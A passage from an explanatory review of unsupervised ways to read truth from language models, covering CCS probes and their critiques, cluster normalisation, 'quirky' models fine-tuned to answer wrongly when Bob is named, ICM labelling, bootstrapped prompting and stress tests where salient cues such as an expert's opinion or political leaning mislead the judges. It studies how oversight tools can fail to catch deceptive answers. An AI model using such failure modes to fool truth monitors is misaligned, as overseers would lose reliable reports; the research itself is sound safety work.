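| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average gain of 4 points comes mostly from T5. Without it, the gain would be less than 2 points. The supervised probe did much better than CCS on every model, so the activations contain a good deal of information that CCS does not find.

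Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS still works when a model's answers become unreliable. They put absurdly wrong answers in front of each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8% with activations from the encoder, which reads the text, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with activations from the decoder, which writes the answer. Correct answers in front of the question had a similar effect to wrong ones, so the prefix may have confused the model without prompting it to answer falsely.

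CCS has done less well on some harder tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS accuracies of 67.0% on GSM8K, 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 53.0% on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers.

### Deciding which side means "true"

The loss does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". If a probe assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a pair, a reversed probe assigns 0.1 and 0.9 and has the same loss of 0.01. Training can therefore produce a probe that separates true statements from false ones but labels them the wrong way round.

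Burns and colleagues resolved this in their tests by scoring both versions against the known answers and reporting the higher accuracy. This slightly favours CCS over zero-shot answers, which are scored only one way. On a test set of 400 questions, coin flips would average 52% under this rule.

In practice, a few labelled questions are enough to identify the probe's correct direction. If a probe separates true from false with 71% accuracy, a majority vote over 25 randomly chosen labelled questions will give the correct direction about 99% of the time. But someone still has to supply the labels, and the labelled questions should resemble those the probe will judge.

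Burns and colleagues also describe a way to use logic to tell which side of the probe is true. Suppose the probe puts "Norway hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics" and "Switzerland hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics" on opposite sides. One is then true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. Whichever side the probe puts that combined statement on is the false side. They did not test this idea, which needs a model whose activations also reflect the truth of combined statements.

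### A loss that any feature can minimise

The case for CCS depends on truth having a structure that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy this structure.

The proof starts with any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. If the probe outputs *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h*, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The table compares truth with an arbitrary feature, whether the question mentions the Olympics.

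| Question | Truth: *p*₊, *p*₋ | Mentions the Olympics: *p*₊, *p*₋ |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Did Norway host the 1948 Winter Olympics? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Did Switzerland host the 1948 Winter Olympics? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both probes have a loss of zero on all four questions, but the Olympics probe answers only two of them correctly. A developer who sees only the loss cannot tell the two probes apart.

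A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for probabilities in between. They first correct a flaw in the confidence term, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Their version squares the smallest of *p*₊, *p*₋, 1 − *p*₊ and 1 − *p*₋. With this correction, replacing both probabilities in a pair with their complements never changes the loss. Changing 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.7 reverses the verdict from "Yes" to "No", but the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 in both cases. Reversing any probe's verdicts on selected questions can therefore produce any desired set of verdicts at the same loss.

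The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can detect the Olympics feature only if the model's activations contain a suitable direction. That direction must combine the question's subject with the "Yes" or "No" ending, because the probe must give opposite outputs for the two texts. Experiments are needed to determine whether CCS learns such features in practice.

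### Inserted words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS mainly on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, with 50 random starting points per experiment. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many probes instead identified the inserted word with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods for finding structure in data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, also found the word instead of the sentiment. A probe trained on true labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the sentiment.

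Real datasets rarely contain such an odd pair of words, so another experiment used a character's opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was weaker and became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

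The result does not establish that the probes detected a representation of Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, they may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the last word of the text. To test a less obvious cue, the researchers described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company, and left her opinion on the final question out of the prompt. Nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answer on texts about companies, while most did well on other topics.

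Burns has suggested that only a few features behave like truth, so a developer could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Adding more rules of logic may not separate these beliefs from the truth. If Alice's beliefs are coherent, they also obey the rules for "and" and "or", so the method with combined statements would find the side that Alice believes.

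### Why the most prominent feature wins

Later work suggests that CCS works mostly because truth is salient, meaning that the model represents it strongly compared with other features. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with one loss term removed. On the five datasets where CCS worked well, average accuracy was 95.6% with both terms, 93.8% with only the confidence term and 65.4% with only the consistency term. The consistency term, which encodes the rule about contradictory statements that motivated the method, therefore contributes little to these results on its own.

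The confidence term requires probabilities far from 0.5, which a probe can achieve most easily along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. The term therefore favours salient features, whether or not they relate to truth. The consistency term alone can be satisfied by a direction along which the activations hardly vary. The probe then gives every text a probability near 0.5, so the probabilities in each pair add up to about 1 without containing any useful information.

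Burns and colleagues had already found that using PCA to find the direction of greatest variance in the differences between paired activations gives 70.1% accuracy, close to the 71.2% of CCS. They took this as evidence that truth is easy to find, but it is equally compatible with Farquhar and colleagues' view that both methods find whatever is most prominent.

A distracting feature can also occur without anyone inserting it. CCS averaged only 59% accuracy on COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that ranks directions by how strongly they distinguish the paired texts relative to the overall variation. The top direction for COPA separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, such as guests who went hungry from guests who were gracious. The second direction predicted the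 right answer with 70% accuracy, but someone without labels would have had no obvious reason to choose it.

### Cluster normalisation

If CCS picks the most salient feature, removing salient distractions before training should help. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, do this by extending the normalisation step. They average each question's "Yes" and "No" activations, which should largely cancel out the difference between true and false texts, and cluster the questions by these averages. They then normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset.

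The earlier example illustrates the idea. Suppose that the word "Banana" adds 3 to "Yes" texts and subtracts 3 from "No" texts, while "Shed" does the reverse. Ordinary normalisation subtracts 10 from every "Yes" text, which leaves the following values:

| "Yes" text | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| True, with "Banana" | 4 | 1 |
| False, with "Banana" | 2 | −1 |
| True, with "Shed" | −2 | 1 |
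| False, with "Shed" | −4 | −1 |

With ordinary normalisation, the sign of the number depends on the inserted word, but subtracting a separate average for each cluster (13 for "Banana" and 7 for "Shed") makes the sign depend on whether the statement is true.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues on smaller models. The table shows the accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B.

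| Method | With random words | With Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Probe trained on true labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalisation recovers more than half of the performance lost to the random words, measured against the supervised probe. The results with Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues report that most of Mistral's ordinary CCS probes scored near chance on the reviews but only a few followed Alice, so something other than her opinion may have misled the probes. Cluster normalisation generally helped CCS on the other models they tested, but it made Phi-2's results worse in this experiment.

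Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice. Ordinary CCS probes already gave mostly correct answers, so there was no distraction to remove. They think model size is the most likely reason, since Mistral-7B has a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla and did not represent Alice's implied opinion prominently.

Cluster normalisation also did not make the probe less sensitive to prompt wording. On a set of statements that includes common misconceptions, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with one that introduced a careful professor. With cluster normalisation the scores were 0.65 and 0.76. A supervised probe scored 0.81 with both prompts. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method removes distracting features but cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

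Cluster normalisation can also remove the truth signal. A model may work out the answer while reading the question, before it reaches "Yes" or "No". The average of the two activations would then contain the answer, and the clusters could separate questions by whether the right answer is "Yes". The "Yes" texts in a cluster would then be all true or all false, so normalisation would erase the difference the probe is meant to find. Laurito and colleagues say that the averages seem to contain no such information in practice, but that this needs further study. In stress tests reported in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), salient features still misled CCS, and trying cluster normalisation did not change the overall conclusions.

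### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

None of these experiments shows whether a probe can recover the truth from a model that has learned to give false answers. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of twelve datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training data gave the right answer when the prompt contained the name Alice and an answer with a systematic error when it contained Bob.

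In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. "22 + 59 = 81" is true, but a model trained on Bob's answers labels it "False" and labels "22 + 59 = 91" "True". Alice and Bob both reject 75 as the sum, so Bob's answers are not just the correct labels reversed.

The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applies it to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model only on easy questions, where it answers truthfully, and want to know the truth where it does not. Mallen and colleagues measure success as

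(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is an average AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is 0.87, from a probe trained on true answers in Alice's contexts. An AUROC of 0.70 would therefore recover half of the gap. The table also gives approximate AUROCs calculated from these averages.

| Probe on paired texts | Training questions | Gap recovered | Approximate AUROC |
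|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with true labels | Alice, easy | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA | Alice, easy | 54% | 0.71 |
| CCS | All | 15% | 0.58 |
| PCA | All | 36% | 0.65 |

In the first three rows, the probes detected true statements in Bob's contexts better than the model's false answers would suggest, even though they never saw Bob's name in training. The activations must therefore contain information about truth that does not depend on the answer the model has learned to give.

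However, CCS did well only when it was trained on questions selected because the model was known to answer them truthfully. Such questions are easy to label, and a probe that uses the labels does better. CCS recovered only 15% of the gap when it was trained on every question, including those that nobody can check, which is where not needing labels should help. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". The two names may have acted as a distraction, like "Banana" and "Shed", though the experiments do not test this explanation.

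Mallen and colleagues also used labels to choose the direction of the CCS probes, taking them from questions in Alice's contexts. This can make a probe look better than its training justifies. Even probes with random weights fairly often separated true from false statements reasonably well after labels fixed their direction.

CCS was also sensitive to the wording of the questions. For Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when all questions used the same template. With ten or more templates of different styles, it recovered none of the gap (−1%), while logistic regression on the same pairs recovered 83%. Putting the varied texts inside a standard frame that ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct raised CCS's recovery to 52%.

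CCS did have one advantage over the supervised probes. Supervised probes that used the model's later layers sometimes copied its false output, while CCS and PCA rarely did. If either worked well on Alice's easy questions, it usually worked on Bob's hard ones too, so a developer could predict from checkable questions whether such a probe would transfer. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method with the same tendency.

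The experiments with quirky models don't show what happens with errors that arise naturally. Each model had been trained to give right answers in Alice's contexts, and only light fine-tuning made its answers differ in Bob's. When a model repeats a misconception from its training data in every sample, its activations may not contain the right answer at all. Even if they do, researchers may not know which prompts would elicit it, as Alice's contexts did for the quirky models.

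CCS also needs one direction that separates true from false in both texts of a pair, and not every model has one. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. These tests used negated sentences instead of "Yes" and "No" endings, but they suggest that more capable models represent truth more consistently. That should help CCS, although more capable models may also represent the opinions of characters like Alice more clearly.

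## Labelling a whole dataset for coherence

CCS examines statements in pairs, and any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy its loss. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in 2025, which instead labels the whole dataset together. It searches for true-or-false labels that a model can predict from one another and that don't break any stated rule of logic. A developer can then train a judge on these labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

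### A score for a set of labels

ICM uses a base model, one trained only to predict text. Each item is a claim followed by the words "I think this claim is", and the label is "True" or "False". To see how well one label fits the rest, ICM puts all the other items and their labels in the prompt and reads off the probability that the model assigns to this label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

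*P*(*D*) = Σ ln P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all other labelled items).

The full score of a labelled dataset *D* is

*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*),

where *I* counts contradictions between labels and the weight α is usually 50. The rules of logic are simple. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
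2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score works.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | *P* | *I* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
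| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the second row reverse all those in the first. CCS could not distinguish two such solutions, but ICM can, because the base model has learned from text what "harmless" and "True" mean. ICM therefore needs no labelled questions to decide which set of labels is correct.

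Labelling everything true gets the best score in the table. The model can easily predict the next label in a row of identical ones, and the contradiction penalty of 4 (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice) is small next to the weight of 50 on predictability. In ICM's experiments, maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

### The search

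Trying every possible labelling is out of the question, since 1,000 items have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. ICM gives random labels to eight items and then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items that share a rule with labelled ones are up to 100 times as likely to come up.
2. It gives the item the label that the model finds more probable in view of the existing labels.
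3. If the new label contradicts another, it compares the consistent ways to label the two items and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by *d*, it accepts with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where the temperature *T* is 10/(1 + 0.99 ln *n*) at step *n*.

Suppose a run on the four statements starts with a single random label, "True" for statement 1, to which the model assigns a probability of 0.4. The score is 50 ln 0.4, or −45.8. The search then picks statement 2, which the model also labels "True". This breaks a rule, so the search compares "True, False" with "False, True" and chooses the second, where each label has a probability of 0.8 given the other. This corrects the wrong starting label and raises the score to −22.3.

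Next, the search picks statement 4 and labels it "True". If each of the three labels now has a probability of 0.85, the score falls to −24.4 even though the new label is right, because every additional label adds a negative term. This early, the search accepts the change with a probability of about 0.7. After 1,000 steps, it would accept a fall of the same size with a probability of 0.2. Finally, it labels statement 3 "False". All four labels now have a probability of 0.9 and the score rises to −21.1, so the search accepts the change.

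In practice, runs took two to four steps per item. Deliberately making all eight starting labels wrong lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, because later steps can revise early labels.

### Results against gold and human labels

In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 base models had to judge solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems and answers to TruthfulQA questions, choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses from the Alpaca dataset, and tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The model had 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other datasets. The table shows test accuracy after training or prompting with labels from different sources.

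| Task | Gold or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person per label) | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

GPT-4o's labels are majority votes over ten samples, so the last two columns compare coherence across a dataset with agreement among one model's answers. Coherence did better on all four tasks, even though GPT-4o had been trained on human feedback and the Llama models had not.

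The widest gap, on TruthfulQA, is also the least reliable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that the consistency rule for this dataset used the true labels. It required all true answers to a question to have the same label, and all false answers to have the opposite one. When the question is which is the biggest European city that does not host a national government, the rule links the labels of "London", "Rome", "Moscow" and "Saint Petersburg". A model that knows London is a capital can then label "Saint Petersburg" correctly without knowing anything about it. This leak of the true labels probably does not explain the whole result, because removing the consistency rule made the TruthfulQA labels only moderately worse.

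The gender task is an example of work that people do badly. Five annotators were 60% accurate on 100 test pairs and 53.8% accurate on the training pairs, so examples labelled by people could not teach the model much. With ICM-labelled examples, the model reached about 80%. However, Shrivastava and colleagues measured 75% for the same base model without any examples and 78% with gold-labelled ones. The model therefore had most of its advantage over people before it saw any examples, and ICM could add only a little.

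### A reward model trained on coherent labels

The ICM team also trained a reward model, a judge that scores a chatbot's responses during reinforcement learning. Its job is similar to a truthfulness judge's, but honesty is only one of the qualities it rewards. The team collected 5,000 pairs of responses and had the Claude 4 Sonnet base model label whether one response in each pair was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other.

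These texts are too long to fit in one prompt, so the search used fine-tuning. It split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used that model to relabel the remaining part. Where labels contradicted each other, the search kept the label the model was most confident about.

On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better response, the reward model reached an average accuracy of 0.79. It did 6% better than a model trained on 512 high-quality human labels, but worse than one trained on 5,000. The 5,000-label model's lead came mostly from two difficult parts of the benchmark, where it reached 0.66 and most of the others were close to guessing. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM labels were slightly better than the same number of human labels.

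The team then used the reward models to train two assistants. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the two equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the assistant trained on ICM labels did better. The stronger base model seems to have been better able to learn from human labels, and it did not make them unnecessary.

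### Which concept the labels share

Coherent labels can share any concept that the model connects with the task description. To show where this fails, the ICM team built a task around an imagined person who likes poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun", and the prompt asked which poem was better. ICM's labels matched the person's preference no better than chance, because neither the prompt nor the model's idea of a good poem pointed to it.

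Truth has an advantage over the sun poems because the prompt names it and the model has read a great deal about it. But the model may connect the word "true" with something else, such as what most people believe. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to label survey answers according to the views of a particular country or US political group. On a set of American political questions, prompts with ICM labels predicted a group's majority answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% for prompts with gold labels. The search can label for either Democrats or Republicans, depending on which group the prompt names. Coherence therefore helps the model apply one point of view consistently, whether or not that view is true, and the prompt has to select the right one.

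The same study compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were scattered at random. The random errors lowered scores by about eight points on both survey datasets, and the original ICM experiments found a similar advantage for coherent labels on their benchmarks. Random label errors usually do less harm than systematic ones because they average out over many examples, but a prompt holds at most a few hundred. ICM's errors follow a concept the model has already learned, so the labels still form a pattern it can use. These errors do little damage if that concept is close to the truth, but if it competes with the truth, coherent labels reinforce it more effectively than labels with random errors.

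*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes ICM as a close relative of a search for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. In the paper's view, the supervision is already contained in that model. The paper proves that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. But a base model is trained to approximate human writing, which contains popular errors, so the theorem gives no assurance for questions where most texts are wrong.

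Another experiment tested whether coherence could reveal deception. GPT-5 solved small groups of related mathematics problems, either honestly or under instructions to be wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it read each one alone. But when it read the solutions together, the honest ones did more to help it predict one another. This is encouraging because the model could not follow the mathematics. The result may not hold if a deceiver makes the same mistake throughout, since those solutions would also support each other.

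### Bootstrapped prompting

ICM is expensive because each step scores every label collected so far. Labelling 1,000 items takes at least 500,000 runs of the model. Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether a cheaper procedure would do as well, and called it bootstrapping:

1. The model labels a random subset of the items without seeing examples.
2. Eight of these items go into a prompt, four labelled "True" and four "False", and the model labels another subset.
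3. The new labels supply 128 examples for the final prompt.

After each round, a program can also enforce consistency. For a GSM8K problem, it labels the highest-scoring solution and any others with the same numerical answer "True", and the rest "False". If the model rates even the highest-scoring solution as false, the program labels them all "False". With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes, whereas ICM took hours to label 256 on four graphics processors.

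Bootstrapping with consistency recovered 83% to 100% of the accuracy gap between a prompt without examples and one with many gold examples. With fine-tuning instead of prompting, it recovered 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

Even examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the prompting gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of gold examples. Examples evidently help a base model by showing it the format and the kind of task, whether or not their labels are correct. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, after which Llama tends to write a number, and this lowered accuracy when the prompt contained no examples. Much of ICM's improvement over plain prompting therefore had little to do with coherence.

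Increasing the dataset from 2,000 items to about 30,000 improved fine-tuning on gold labels by about ten points. The unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some collapsed to an accuracy of 50% to 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large set of gold labels teaches the model something new, while labels it generates itself can only bring out what it has already learned.

### When something is more prominent than truth

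All of these experiments took place under favourable conditions. About half of the items were true, every item had a right answer, and no other feature of the text stood out more than truth. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that violate each of these conditions.

The experiments tested bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM, along with CCS, PCA and an "easy-to-hard" probe. The probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would learn a general signal of truth. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, and some used the 70-billion-parameter version. The models gave verdicts without written reasoning, and no method fine-tuned a judge.

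In one test, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor gives the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. This cut the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, which fits the earlier experiments in which CCS probes followed Alice's opinion.

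These are grade-school problems, so a current model that works through the arithmetic first would probably ignore the professor. We therefore can't infer much about such judges from the size of the drop. The risk is greater for claims that a judge cannot check by reasoning, where an expert's opinion may be the strongest cue it has.

The next test used the LIAR dataset with no added text. The dataset contains political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are unrelated in the version used here. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method gave labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, nearly every method still matched political leaning better, except for some that combined many probes.

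For truthfulness judges, this is the most worrying of the results, because the methods picked out the wrong concept even though the prompt specified the right one. Part of the reason may be that a model of this size has too little information about many of the claims, which would leave political leaning as the clearest pattern in the data. Even so, the label errors would be systematic, and a judge trained on these labels would learn to classify statements as true or false by their political leaning.

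The result was similar for online comments. When the task was to label whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

### Lopsided data and questions of value

If the claims in a training set are all true or all false, the normalisation in CCS should subtract the truth signal as well. Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct GSM8K solutions. Training only on correct solutions hurt CCS and PCA, but both probes did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions as they did with balanced data.

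They describe the second result as surprising but do not explain it. Perhaps correct solutions are more alike, while wrong ones differ more in how wrong they look, so some of the signal remains after the subtraction. A developer who doesn't know the share of true claims in a dataset also doesn't know which of the two cases applies.

Data are often lopsided when the aim is to find rare failures. In another dataset, the judge had to distinguish sequences of ordinary computer commands from sequences that secretly downloaded malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use these training data, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama but 0.67 with the smaller.

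Even with balanced data, performance was poor, partly because of distracting features such as length. Authorship is another possible distraction. A weaker model wrote some of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could look successful by detecting that model's commands.

The last set of tests mixed GSM8K solutions with political value statements, for instance about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good judge would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to value statements, which are neither true nor false. Canavan and colleagues measured this with a ratio,

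relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / (½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*V*) + ¼(μ*_G* − μ*_V*)²),

where *G* stands for the scores of the mathematics solutions, *V* for those of the value statements, and μ for the averages. If both groups have the same average and spread, the ratio is 0.5. If the value statements all get the same middling score, it is 1.

Every method that used no gold labels for the task had a ratio below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If the averages are equal, a ratio of 0.6 means that the scores of the value statements are spread 82% as widely as those of the mathematics solutions. The methods were thus either nearly as confident about values as about mathematics, or had learned to tell the two subjects apart, as CCS did. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapped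 prompting ended up labelling all politically liberal statements as correct. Each round used the previous round's labels as examples, so a slight initial bias could develop into a consistent rule.

### Ensembles and easy labelled data

If the most prominent feature is the wrong one, truth may still be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the main PCA directions. In one version, each new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the existing group on more than half of the items, and −1 otherwise. This keeps the probes from cancelling each other out, but the combined result can still track a feature other than truth.

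Another version uses easy labelled data to set the weights. Each probe's weight is proportional to exp(AUROC/0.1), with AUROC measured on the statements about numbers, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. A third method trains a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard items and an ordinary classification loss on the easy labelled ones. The unlabelled data should lead the probe to features that matter for the task, and the easy labels should rule out features unrelated to truth.

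Ensembles of PCA directions avoided the political distraction in LIAR, but not the toxicity distraction in the online comments. No combination did well on all the tests, even though true labels helped the unsupervised probes by determining which layer of the model they used and which side counted as true.

Easy labels can exclude only distractions that give wrong answers on easy questions. The statement "54 is larger than 31" has no political content, so a probe that follows political leaning should score near 0.5 on statements like it and receive little weight. A probe that detects what an educated person would believe gets every easy question right, so it can keep its full weight and still be wrong on hard questions where experts hold a misconception.

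Mahbub and colleagues used human labels on the items where ICM was least certain. With four such labels, accuracy for Nigeria, one of the three countries with the worst results, rose by 33 points to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. The gains for Britain and Indonesia were smaller, and all of these figures come from a single random seed. This approach also misses any error that fits well with all the other labels, because the search never selects it for human labelling.

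Labels from a weaker model could also be added. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude agents looked for better ways to train a model on such labels. On small Qwen models, they closed 97% of the gap to training on true labels, compared with 23% for methods that two researchers had tuned. One direction people gave the agents was to combine these labels with unsupervised elicitation. However, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the agents' most effective method did not improve Claude Sonnet 4 by a statistically significant amount.

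### Failures without a warning

People would use these methods mainly where they have no true labels, so a failure may go undetected. Suppose ICM labels 1,000 political statements and marks the left-wing ones "True". These labels are easy to predict from one another and break no rule, and runs from different starting points may well produce the same labels. They would pass every check that a developer could make without knowing the facts. Good results on GSM8K would add to the false confidence, since its maths problems have no political slant to distract the method. Canavan and colleagues mention detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. An inadequate judge used for this task might seem to work until it failed catastrophically.

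Shrivastava and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they tried to reproduce ICM by running the published code on Alpaca with the original settings. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. Mahbub and colleagues had better results with most of their six models, so the collapse is not inevitable. But stopping the search at 75% would have required knowing the accuracy, which Shrivastava and colleagues could measure only because Alpaca comes with human labels.

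## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Most of the methods so far use agreement to label answers without changing the model that wrote them. Agreement can also be used to train that model. If the trained model then writes the answers that supply the next round of labels, a wrong answer that wins the vote in one round becomes more likely to win it in the next.

### Factuality tuning without references

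An early method avoids this loop because it computes its labels only once. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters to write more accurate biographies and medical answers. The version that uses no reference texts works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt, such as ten short biographies of the same person.
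2. GPT-3.5 splits each response into single claims and turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?".
3. Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that match.
4. Each claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and each response gets the average score of its claims.
5. For every pair of responses with different scores, an algorithm called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes the higher-scoring one more probable relative to the other.

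If 14 of 20 answers put Ma's birth in 1955 and 6 put it in 1953, the 1955 claim scores 0.7. A second version of the score adds the squares of the two shares, 0.7 and 0.3. The result, 0.58, is the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement agree.

Neither formula uses the date in the biography itself, so a response with the date 1953 gets the same reward as one with 1955. The training mainly teaches the model to write about subjects on which its answers are stable.

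The table gives the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts per response, as counted by FactScore, a program that checks claims against Wikipedia. In the last column, FactScore also chose the preferred responses, which gives that version an advantage in this test.

| Model and task | Before preference training | Trained on repeated answers | Trained on FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.5 correct, 6.5 incorrect | 9.7 correct, 2.4 incorrect | 14.5 correct, 3.7 incorrect |
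| Llama-2, biographies | 13.5 correct, 6.5 incorrect | 11.7 correct, 3.5 incorrect | 19.3 correct, 2.8 incorrect |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.0 correct, 6.9 incorrect | 11.5 correct, 5.6 incorrect | 12.6 correct, 4.2 incorrect |
| Llama-2, medical | 10.7 correct, 6.2 incorrect | 12.9 correct, 5.3 incorrect | 13.3 correct, 3.0 incorrect |

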